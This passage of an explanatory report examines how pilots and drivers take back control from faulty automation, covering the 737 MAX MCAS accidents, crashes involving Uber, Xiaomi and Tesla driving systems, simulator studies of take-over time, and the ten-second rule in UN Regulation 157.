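Boeing's safety case depended on a simple match, in RPD terms, in which pilots would recognise "continuous" nose-down movement as runaway trim and carry out the procedure. But MCAS moved the stabiliser intermittently. It ran for up to ten seconds, stopped when the pilot trimmed, paused for five seconds and started again, so each time the thumb switches seemed to have fixed the problem. A moving trim wheel was not alarming in itself either, because the speed trim system also turns it on ordinary flights.

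There were also stronger cues for other problems. A shaking control column warns that the aircraft is about to stall, while disagreeing airspeed displays call for the unreliable-airspeed checklist. The Lion Air captain asked for that checklist within a minute of lift-off, before MCAS had activated. The problem he had recognised was real, but a different one brought the aircraft down. His first officer then spent much of the flight finding and reading the wrong checklist.

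The MAX was supposed to display "AOA DISAGREE" when the two angle-of-attack readings differed, which would have pointed to the sensor. Because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional extra gauge. Lion Air had not bought the gauge, so the message never appeared. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the crews had no way to link a bad sensor to a moving stabiliser.

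The Lion Air captain met the four-second assumption in one sense, since he pulled back on the column less than two seconds after MCAS first activated. But KNKT notes that he was reacting to the force on the column, not to MCAS. The stabiliser moved for ten seconds, and he trimmed only after it stopped. At the second activation, he took eight seconds to use the trim switches. Whether his response was fast or slow depends on which action is timed, and neither action shows that he understood the fault.

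### Should a trained crew have coped?

Boeing argued that the pilots should have diagnosed the problem quickly and followed a longstanding procedure, Koenig and Krisher reported in *Safety board* for the Associated Press. There is some evidence for this, since one crew did exactly that on the same aircraft with the same fault. The captain of flight 610 also kept control of the aircraft for minutes by trimming enough.

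KNKT also criticised the accident crew. The unreliable-airspeed checklist was listed on the handbook's cover, yet the first officer took more than a minute to find it and at one point told the captain there wasn't one. His training records already mentioned trouble with checklists and handling the aircraft. The captain did not clearly divide the work or declare an emergency, so controllers kept giving the crew new headings to fly.

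The crew of Ethiopian 302 let the aircraft get too fast. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the NTSB and France's BEA agreed that MCAS had played a central part in the crash but objected that the report said too little about the crew's performance.

These criticisms are fair, but they do not justify the four-second assumption. The crew that succeeded had an extra pilot and a captain who knew about the new sensor, and still took 55 times as long as Boeing had assumed. The Ethiopian crew knew about the first crash and chose the right procedure, but did not trim fully before using the cut-out switches. A safety case has to hold for the crews that airlines employ, including a first officer with a weak training record who is having a bad day. Boeing had assumed that MAX pilots would have experience on the previous 737, but the Ethiopian first officer had gone straight to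 the MAX.

### The redesign and the new rules

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS in three main ways:

- It compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It activates only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and does not start again because a pilot has trimmed.
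- It can never move the stabiliser so far that pulling on the column cannot overcome it.

A pilot who misdiagnoses the fault can now keep flying while working it out. The FAA also required that the previously missing sensor message work on every MAX and that pilots train for the fault in a simulator. European regulators let crews pull a circuit breaker to stop the control column from shaking when the warning is false.

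The rules on what manufacturers may assume about pilots have been harder to change. The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alarm a fault could set off, and to develop proper methods for checking manufacturers' assumptions. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted response times to be based on research, and manufacturers to justify the figure for each failure.

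In December 2020 Congress ordered the FAA to require that safety assessments of significant changes to existing airliners use realistic pilot response times. The FAA's general rule on system safety, updated in August 2024, requires aircraft to give crews the information they need to act in time. Neither the law nor the rule sets how many seconds a manufacturer may assume pilots will take to respond.

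## Cars supervised by a driver: Tempe, Tongling and Texas

Boeing expected trained pilots to notice misbehaving automation and correct it within seconds. Drivers who supervise level 2 systems, which steer, accelerate and brake, have much the same job, usually with no special training. These systems are now common. In China, 70% of new passenger cars in 2026 had one, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

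In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the supervisor was looking at a phone. In Tongling, China, the driver responded within about a second but still hit a concrete barrier. In Katy, Texas, the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator to the floor.

### Tempe: the software detected her but predicted the wrong path

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Uber employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat and supervise. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

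| Seconds before impact | The software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman about 107 metres away and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes this to an unknown object that is not moving | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes to a bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | Still looking down |
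| 1.5 | Changes to an unknown object partly in the SUV's lane, and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes to a bicycle directly ahead; holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |
| 0 | Hits the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

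The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software failed to predict where she would go. It predicted an object's path from the object's type and past positions, so a vehicle in a traffic lane was predicted to continue along that lane. But each time the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the past positions. Without them it could not calculate the object's speed, and it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. A few successive positions would have shown that the woman was walking steadily across the road.

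The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crosswalk. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally encountered pedestrians doing this.

People also misidentify situations at first, but the captain at the clothes chute remembered his crews' earlier reports and eventually used them to form a better explanation. Uber's software lost its earlier observations of an object whenever it reclassified that object.

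### A pause for an operator who had no warning

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that only hard braking could prevent a collision. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any such braking, because the system produced false alarms and engineers did not want these to make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software would check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator could take over. But no alert sounded when the pause began, so the design relied on the operator having already noticed the danger.

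Uber had designed the software to brake hard after the pause only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. Braking could no longer prevent it, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded its alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

The Volvo also came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber had switched both off because their radar might interfere with Uber's own. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, later re-created the crash on a test track with a standard car of the same model. The car either stopped before reaching the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

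The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking. This seems a little too short. The investigators apparently subtracted the 2.1 seconds that the SUV needed to stop from the time left before impact, but a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. From 44 mph, with the grip that police measured, the SUV needed about 21 metres to stop, which it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. On that basis, an attentive operator would have had roughly 3 to 4.5 seconds, depending on when they would first have seen her, and the actual operator looked up at about the end of that time.

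The driver had streamed a video throughout the trip and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident. Supervisors get plenty of feedback like this, which suggests that looking away is safe.

The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause of the crash and that Uber's weak oversight contributed to it. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. When Uber resumed testing, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds.

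### Tongling: a fast response with too little time

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was driving at 116 km/h on an expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province. Its level 2 system, Navigate on Autopilot, was on. Roadworks had closed part of the road ahead, and concrete barriers sent traffic across to the opposite carriageway. The car hit a barrier and caught fire, killing all three people inside.

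The public account of the last seconds depends on Xiaomi's own log, which Zhu reproduces in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The system is on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Warning of an obstacle ahead; the car starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, turns the wheel 22 degrees left and presses the brake pedal 31% of the way |
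| 22:44:26 | The driver turns the wheel 1 degree right, with the brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier at about 97 km/h |

The log records times only in whole seconds, so the warning came roughly two to four seconds before the impact. In that time the car covered between 60 and 120 metres. With the same hard braking as in the motorway example, it would have needed about 86 metres to stop. No driver could have stopped in time with two seconds' warning, but with four seconds a driver could just have done so by braking fully within one second of the warning.

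This driver responded within about a second, which would be an excellent result in a test of take-over time, but only braked moderately and turned the wheel. The log doesn't show why the driver didn't brake harder. The driver may not yet have understood that there was concrete across the lane, or may have feared losing control by braking hard while steering.

It also cannot show how well the driver had been supervising. Yicai Global's *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation* blames the driver for misusing the system. The two earlier warnings partly support that, but the second came more than seven minutes before the obstacle alert. The car's owner, who was engaged to one of the victims, doubted Xiaomi's account.

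The hardware may have mattered too. According to Gizmochina (2025), the car was the version of the SU7 that relied on cameras and lacked lidar, a laser-based sensor that the more expensive versions had. Nobody has shown that lidar would have detected the barrier sooner.

### Why watching the road is not enough

Making supervisors look at the road, the obvious remedy after Tempe, may not prevent a crash. Trent Victor and colleagues tested this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), in which people on a test track supervised a very reliable automated car as it followed another vehicle. After half an hour, the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation did not respond. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither these nor explicit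 instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes.

Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers had to understand that they needed to act, and that looking at the threat did not guarantee that they did. The RPD model suggests why. A stationary car ahead is a cue to brake for someone who is driving, but someone who has watched the automation brake correctly for half an hour expects it to brake again. This expectancy proves wrong only once their own car has come closer than usual without braking. By then much of the time budget has gone, so a supervisor can be slower to respond than an equally attentive driver.

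Because they were on a test track, some drivers may have assumed that the researchers would not let them hit anything solid. Most drivers avoided the object, but a 28% failure rate is high for people who were awake, informed and watching.

### Monitoring the driver

Cars monitor their drivers in two main ways. Sensors in the steering wheel detect hands or small turning forces, and cameras follow the driver's head and eyes. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They soon learned to respond to reminders before the warnings escalated, but touching the wheel at the right moment doesn't require much attention to traffic. Earlier that year, the IIHS had graded the safeguards on 14 partly automated systems, rating 11 poor and only one acceptable.

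China's compulsory standard for level 2 systems, GB 47955-2026, requires driver monitoring. Regulators approved it on 27 June 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's report of the ministry's announcement, *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). The ministry began work on it in 2024, so it was not simply a response to Tongling. The standard has more detailed requirements for detecting the driver's state than UN Regulation 171, the international rule for supervised systems, and adds some track tests.

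Under the draft of April 2026, the car would continuously check whether the driver's hands were off the wheel or eyes off the road, according to Gasgoo's *Draft for Approval of Mandatory National Standard*. Warnings would escalate from a prompt to an instruction to take over. Drivers who let go or looked away too many times would be unable to switch the system back on for a set period, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026). An earlier draft had set this period at at least 30 minutes. Xiaomi and Tesla were among the many companies that helped write the April draft. It gave newly approved models 13 months from the start date to comply fully, and existing models 25 months.

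A lockout gives drivers a reason to pay attention, and it would stop the worst offenders. It would do less for a driver like the one at Tongling, who needed an earlier warning of the barrier. The April draft also has rules for what a car should do when it reaches the limits of its design, and these could help such a driver more.

Monitoring should at least detect a sleeping driver. Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past flares and cones on a motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car parked at the scene of an earlier crash. Two officers inside were seriously injured but left hospital the next day, and two others ran clear. The 22-year-old driver told the California Highway Patrol that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*.

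The Highway Patrol opened an investigation. If the system was on, investigators will have to explain why the car neither woke the driver in time nor stopped for the flares, cones or patrol car. If it was off, this was an ordinary crash caused by a sleeping driver. A crash in Texas four months earlier had shown that a driver's word is not enough to establish whether the system was on.

### Texas: when the driver overrides the car

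On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and broke through the brick wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman in the front room. The driver, who had been delivering food, told investigators that the car was driving itself and that he had passed out.

The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) describes a driver who had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's level 2 system, but overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) where the limit was 30 mph.

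The driver initiated this hand-off. In a level 2 car, the driver can usually take over by steering, braking or accelerating, and the car has to respond at once because the driver is responsible for supervising and correcting the system.

*我曾信任系统,直到它操控着车撞向石墩* (2025), a Shanghai news report from 上观新闻, describes a successful override by a Chinese test driver, Kang Lin. He was supervising a car at 90 km/h on an elevated road when he saw a damaged sign ahead. The word "slow" had mostly fallen off, leaving a ring of flashing red lights. Kang expected the software to mistake it for a red traffic light, so he moved his foot to the accelerator. The car braked hard, he pressed the pedal almost at the same moment, and the traffic behind did not hit him. Kang had tested nearly every such system on the Chinese market, experience that few drivers have, so he could recognise a situation that would fool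 the software before it reacted.

In Katy, the data show that someone pressed the pedal but not why. The driver may have meant to speed up. His phone contained searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid", according to court records described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), and he allegedly used the accelerator to roll through a stop sign just beforehand. Impatience with a cautious system could explain that, but it does not easily explain the last six seconds, when the pedal went all the way down and he neither braked nor tried to turn away from the house.

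A mistaken override would look similar in the data. Drivers sometimes press the accelerator when they mean to brake, then press harder because the car is not slowing down. Tesla's head of self-driving, Ashok Elluswamy, said the pedal was still down after the crash, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. That would fit either a pedal error or an unconscious driver whose foot was resting on the pedal. The driver says he passed out, and he has not said that he was trying to brake. Medical tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs, but they do not rule out every way of losing consciousness.

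Texas prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, and the victim's family sued both him and Tesla. The NTSB has not concluded that the pedal data clears Tesla's software, though some news reports treated the data that way. Its findings are preliminary, and in July it was still working out the probable cause. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, has its own investigation.

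A driver can also press the pedal he intends to but misunderstand what it does. In Key Largo, Florida, in 2019, a Tesla driver using Autopilot kept his foot on the accelerator while he reached for a dropped phone. He expected the car to brake for obstacles, but pressing the accelerator overrode its automatic speed control. The car hit a parked SUV and killed a woman standing next to it. He had taken over part of the driving without realising it, which is another case of losing track of the system's mode.

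It is hard to design for both deliberate and mistaken overrides. If the car always follows the driver's input, it will carry out Kang's correction, but it will also carry out a mistake. If it resists any input that conflicts with its sensor readings, a faulty reading could make it resist a driver who is right, as happened to pilots of the 737 MAX. A car could limit sudden acceleration when a wall is ahead and the driver is not steering, while leaving the brakes and steering under the driver's control. Some cars already have protection against pedal errors, though much of it works only at parking speeds.

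### Do supervised systems prevent crashes overall?

Individual crashes cannot show whether supervised systems make roads more dangerous, because people also crash without automation and nobody reports the crashes a system prevented. Manufacturers argue that software does not get tired or look at a phone, and that the driver is there to catch its errors. According to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, Tesla claims one major crash per several million miles with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and presents this as much better than the American average.

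The comparison is unfair, which weakens the argument. The average includes old cars without modern safety equipment. Drivers also choose when to use the system, and may switch it off in bad weather or difficult traffic. The figure also measures the car and driver together. Because drivers catch some of the car's mistakes, it is little help in judging how safe the car would be with an inattentive supervisor.

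The Next Web compares it with the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, which is roughly four times the human average. This comparison is also unfair, because the robotaxis are a small fleet that is supervised differently, and operators have to report minor bumps that ordinary drivers often don't report.

A better test compares similar cars with and without the feature. The IIHS and a sister organisation that analyses insurance claims did this for older Nissan and BMW systems, and in 2024 they reported no clear evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. Newer systems may do better. However, the IIHS has found that automatic emergency braking cuts rear-end crashes by about half. With that feature, the person still drives and doesn't have to stay alert while the car does the driving.

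Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, reports that NHTSA is investigating Tesla's system after crashes in which the system did not alert drivers to take control in fog and other poor visibility. The investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars. NHTSA is also investigating 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using self-driving technology.

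## Simulator experiments: how long drivers need to take over

Unlike the supervising drivers in Tempe and Tongling, a fallback user may look away from the road. The car therefore has to issue its take-over request early enough for someone who has not been watching to take over. Researchers have studied how early that is for more than a decade, mostly in driving simulators, where a late response hurts no one.

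### The standard experiment

A volunteer sits in a simulator while the car drives itself along a motorway. The experimenters give the volunteer something else to do, such as playing a game on a tablet. After some minutes an obstacle appears in the lane, the car issues a take-over request, and the volunteer has to brake or steer round the obstacle.

The main measurement is the take-over time, which ends with the driver's first deliberate input. The most common rule counts an input as deliberate once the driver has turned the steering wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way, since smaller movements may be accidental. *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 papers and found steering thresholds from a quarter of a degree to ten degrees. Thirty of the papers timed how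 long drivers took to switch the automation off, which they could sometimes do by pressing a button. A small difference in take-over time between two studies may therefore come from how each study defined it.

These studies usually measure the time budget up to the collision, assuming the car keeps its speed. By that measure, the driver in the motorway example had eight seconds, not 5.5. A budget or buffer in these experiments therefore includes the time the car needs to stop or change lanes.

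### Five seconds or seven

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reported an experiment that many later ones copied. Thirty-two BMW employees, averaging under 28 years old, rode at 120 km/h in a moving simulator. The experimenters told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. A vehicle in front hid an accident in their lane. When the vehicle swerved away, a tone sounded and an icon lit up, with half of the drivers five seconds from the accident and half seven seconds from it. Another group drove the same route by hand.

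Drivers with five seconds to take over acted sooner than those with seven. They first braked after 2.06 seconds on average and first steered after 2.27 seconds, compared with 3.10 and 3.65 seconds. But they generally drove worse. More of them braked, which Gold and colleagues interpreted as an attempt to gain time, and three made an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

The harshest acceleration averaged 6.8 metres per second squared in the five-second group and 5.7 in the seven-second group, a difference that could easily be chance. The people driving by hand manoeuvred far more gently, at 2.9 and 1.8. Even with only five seconds, they were smoother than the returning drivers with seven, so two more seconds did not make up for having been out of the loop. (The comparison groups were tiny, with five and eight people.)

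Fewer than half of the drivers taking back control looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The experimenters had left the middle lane empty, so nobody hit anything there. Later experiments often gave drivers seven seconds, but this experiment did not show that seven seconds was enough.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average take-over time across the studies' 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At the slow end, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry. In one of the fast experiments, people only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, and they took 0.87 seconds.

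Comparing conditions within the same study gives a better idea of causes, because everything else stays the same.

| Condition | Average effect on take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed before the request* | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby* | 0.49 s slower |
| Looking at a task without holding anything | 0.29 s slower |
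| Being able to anticipate the request* | 0.54 s faster |
| Getting a request instead of having to notice the hazard | 0.58 s faster |
| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone* | 1.41 s faster |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Holding a device probably delays drivers so much because they have to put it down and move their hands to the wheel. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, similarly found that tasks that occupied the eyes, mind and hands delayed drivers more than tasks that occupied only the eyes and mind. Zhang and colleagues recommended that drivers not hold devices in any car that might make an urgent takeover request. A screen mounted in the car could be safer.

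Age had no consistent effect, even though older people react more slowly in simple tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that take-over time depends on motivation as well as ability, and that older drivers may take over promptly because they are cautious. Motivation would also explain the effect of the time budget, since a driver with time to spare can check the mirrors and sit up properly before touching the controls.

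Most importantly, the take-over signal should not be only visual, because someone looking at a phone can easily miss an icon on the dashboard. More elaborate designs have done little to speed drivers up. Signals that indicate where the hazard is, for example, had almost no effect on the average take-over time.

That seems to count against the fireground study's prediction that a request should help the driver understand the situation. But a driver who knows where the hazard is may choose a better action without acting any sooner, and take-over time does not measure that. Zhang and colleagues make the same point, and think that preparing and training drivers would achieve more than inventing new signals.

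### Why the average misleads

A car that allows only the average take-over time would give a large share of drivers too little time. Take-over times also have a long tail, because nobody can respond much faster than about a second but some people take much longer.

Suppose that individual take-over times have a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. The 1.3 is an assumption. Zhang and colleagues reported 1.45, but that is the spread of the averages for the 520 conditions, and individual drivers may vary more or less than that. The calculation has three steps:

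- The variance of the logarithms is ln(1 + (1.3 / 2.72)²) ≈ 0.206, so their standard deviation is about 0.454.
- The mean of the logarithms is ln(2.72) − 0.206 / 2 ≈ 0.898.
- On a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so the slowest 1% of drivers take longer than exp(0.898 + 2.326 × 0.454) ≈ 7 seconds.

In this illustration, half of the drivers respond within 2.5 seconds, but one in a hundred takes more than about 7 seconds and one in a thousand more than about 10. In the motorway example, nearly 4% would not have touched the brake within the 5.5 seconds available.

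The real tail of slow responses could be worse than this curve shows, because drivers who never respond have no take-over time and studies leave them out of the average. The curve also does not apply to drivers who have fallen asleep. For reasons like these, Zhang and colleagues warned against using their results to decide what time budget is safe.

### Shorter times on real roads

Drivers on real roads have often been much faster. Google reported in 2015 that its test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond in 272 automation failures. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, calculates an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 cases at four manufacturers.

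Google's drivers were professionals whose job was to watch the car and expect mistakes, and the manufacturers' cases also came from test programmes with trained drivers. Because these people were skilled supervisors, their one-second times reveal little about how long an ordinary fallback user who is reading email would need.

*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) made a closer comparison, between 12 people driving a Tesla on English motorways and 26 using a simulator. Both groups got the same kind of spoken and visual request to take over. The median take-over time was 3.08 seconds on the road and 4.56 in the simulator. The researchers attributed most of the gap to the driving environment, since people in a simulator know they can't crash.

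But the groups differed in other ways. The road drivers had taken extra training, which the insurance required, and had a safety driver next to them. They could take over by braking, steering or using a stalk by the wheel, while the simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen. None of the requests was urgent, and they came every 30 to 45 seconds, so everyone expected the next one. Even so, the slowest response on the road took 15 seconds.

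Eriksson and colleagues concluded that simulators are still good for comparing conditions, because the road and simulator times had a correlation of 0.97. But they had sorted both sets of times from fastest to slowest before comparing them, and almost any two lists sorted this way will be strongly correlated. The correlation is evidence that the two distributions have a similar shape, including the long tail, but it does not show that whatever slows people in a simulator slows them equally on the road.

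### A first input is not regained control

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, studied how long drivers take to steady the car after the automation switches off. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers in a simulator at about 70 mph (113 km/h). The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds.

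In both cases the drivers made few steering corrections for the first ten seconds, then made frequent, exaggerated corrections for another ten to fifteen. Their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. At that speed a car covers more than a kilometre in 40 seconds. The drivers may have started slowly partly because no obstacle forced them to act at once, but a driver who has just swerved round a barrier would presumably not find it easier to steady the steering.

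Drivers held their lane better when the automation switched off regularly every six minutes than in the other drive, where it always switched off while they were looking away. Merat and colleagues concluded that people regain control better when they expect the change. That is plausible, but inattention could also explain the difference.

A slower take-over can be a better one when the driver has a longer time budget. In a 2024 experiment that Liang and colleagues include in their review, drivers at 60 km/h had time budgets of 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds. Their average take-over times were 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. With eleven seconds instead of three, drivers took 1.4 seconds longer to act on average, which left 6.6 more seconds for the manoeuvre and for correcting it.

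In RPD terms, a driver with eleven seconds has time to notice that the first match is wrong, or to check the blind spot. Zhang and colleagues describe a short take-over time as a possible sign of danger, because people respond fastest when they have little choice.

### How much time should the car give?

The studies in the 2026 review recommend fixed time budgets of five to fifteen seconds. They tested different people in different traffic and used different criteria for a good take-over, mainly safety in some studies and comfort or efficiency in others. The suitable budget also depends on speed. One study found seven seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

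Liang and colleagues propose that the result of a take-over follows an inverted U as the time budget grows. It is poor when the budget barely covers the take-over time, improves with a longer budget, and gradually gets worse once the budget is unnecessarily long. They based this curve on the literature and have not fitted it to data.

The rising half has good support, including Gold's experiment, but the falling half is more doubtful. The argument for it is that drivers may think a very early request is a false alarm, or go back to what they were doing. In an experiment with a preparatory warning followed by a request to act, drivers preferred a gap of seven seconds, and paid more attention to their other task when the gap was nine seconds. Other studies found that safety stopped improving but not that it declined, and in one, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

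If the best budget depends on how long the driver will take, a fixed budget will suit some take-overs and not others. Liang and colleagues therefore want the car to adapt it:

**time budget = predicted take-over time + take-over buffer**

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports a simulator experiment to find a suitable buffer. The 57 drivers went through nine scenarios at 100 km/h, which combined three levels of traffic with three versions of a memory task. The car always requested a takeover seven seconds before a crash scene, and the driver had to change lanes. Nobody crashed. Drivers braked and steered more gently, felt less at risk and were more satisfied with their performance when five to six seconds remained after their first input.

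After each take-over, the drivers also said how much more or less time they would have liked, and most wanted more. Those who had responded quickly preferred a median buffer of 6.35 seconds, while slower drivers preferred 5.30 seconds. The researchers turned this into a rule that adds 6.35 seconds if the predicted take-over time is three seconds or less and 5.30 seconds if it is longer.

At 100 km/h a car travels 27.8 metres a second, so the rule gives these results:

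| Predicted take-over time | Buffer | Time budget | Distance at which the car must signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | 6.35 s | 9.07 s | 252 m |
| 3.0 s | 6.35 s | 9.35 s | 260 m |
| 3.1 s | 5.30 s | 8.40 s | 233 m |
| 4.0 s | 5.30 s | 9.30 s | 258 m |

At 100 km/h, a car travels 194 metres in a fixed seven seconds. Most of the results are close to the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157. The formula is flawed because it jumps in the middle, giving a driver who needs slightly longer almost a second less. A smoother formula would easily fix this.

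A more serious weakness of the experiment is that the budget was always seven seconds, so a buffer of five to six seconds meant that the driver had taken over within one or two. The result may show only that quick drivers do well, or that people are quick when the traffic is light. Researchers would have to vary the budget to test whether a slow driver would do equally well with a longer budget and the same buffer.

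No one drove with the adaptive rule either. The researchers compared its time budgets with the ones drivers said they preferred, and the average error was 13% smaller than with a fixed seven-second budget. That gain is modest, given that the rule was based on those same drivers' preferences.

### Surprises and bad predictions

The drivers in this experiment had practised for ten minutes, and each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started. A car owner may go months before getting a first urgent request. Participants in most other studies were also better prepared than that. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, the same people went through several conditions, and drivers took over one second faster the second time than the first. Even the airline pilots in Casner's experiment did worse when they were surprised.

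An adaptive time budget adds another source of error, because the car has to predict the take-over time before it signals. It can base this prediction on sensor data about the traffic, where the driver is looking and whether their hands are free. Measures of mental state, such as heart rate, have been less reliable so far.

Suppose the car predicts that the driver will take over in 2.72 seconds and allows 9.07, but the driver is the one in a hundred who takes seven. That leaves about two seconds, in which the car travels 56 metres at 100 km/h. With the same hard braking as in the motorway example, it needs 64 metres to stop. The driver might still steer round the obstacle, but without the buffer meant to make the take-over comfortable.

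The car could allow for slow drivers by predicting that everyone needs seven seconds. Under the same rule, the budget would be 12.3 seconds, and the car would have to signal 342 metres ahead. That may be easy for the end of a motorway or mapped roadworks, but it is much harder for a stationary vehicle that only the car's own sensors can detect, and impossible when another driver suddenly cuts in. Liang and colleagues accept that their method is not for such emergencies, in which the car has to signal or brake at once.

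A car that detects a problem late can still gain some time by slowing down while it waits for the driver. It covers 252 metres in about nine seconds at 100 km/h, but takes more than eleven seconds at 80 km/h.

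## The ten-second rule for automated cars

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which control speed and steering on roads that have a physical barrier between the two directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The driver is a fallback user and may look away from the road. After issuing a take-over request, the system must keep driving for at least ten seconds, unless the car has a serious fault, and then stop the car if nobody has taken over. This minimum does not depend on predicting how long a particular driver will need.

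The original version of Regulation 157 limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows 130 km/h, and the paragraph numbers below refer to it. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among many rules that the UN might amend in June 2026, so some details may have changed.

### When the car must issue a request

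The system must recognise every situation in which it has to return control to the driver (5.4.1). For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, it must issue the takeover request early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does not respond (5.4.2.1). Unplanned events are those the system could not know about in advance, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry (2.5). For these, and for any failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem (5.4.2.2, 5.4.2.3).

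The covered lane markings in the motorway example are an unplanned event. Regulation 157 would require the software to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over (5.4.3), though it could slow the car down. A car therefore needs a way to hold its course for a few hundred metres without lane markings, such as a detailed map or the path of the vehicle in front.

### From the request to a standstill

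These distances are for a car travelling at 130 km/h whose driver does not respond. They assume the car keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the hardest braking intended for this manoeuvre under the regulation.

| Time since the request | Distance travelled | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | Gives a visual signal plus a sound or vibration (6.4.1), and stops showing films, games and the like on its own screens (6.1.4) |
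| 4 s at the latest | 144 m | Strengthens the warning, which must now include one the driver can feel (5.4.3.2, 6.4.1) |
| 10 s at the earliest | 361 m | Starts the minimal-risk manoeuvre and switches on its hazard lights (5.4.4.1, 5.5.2) |
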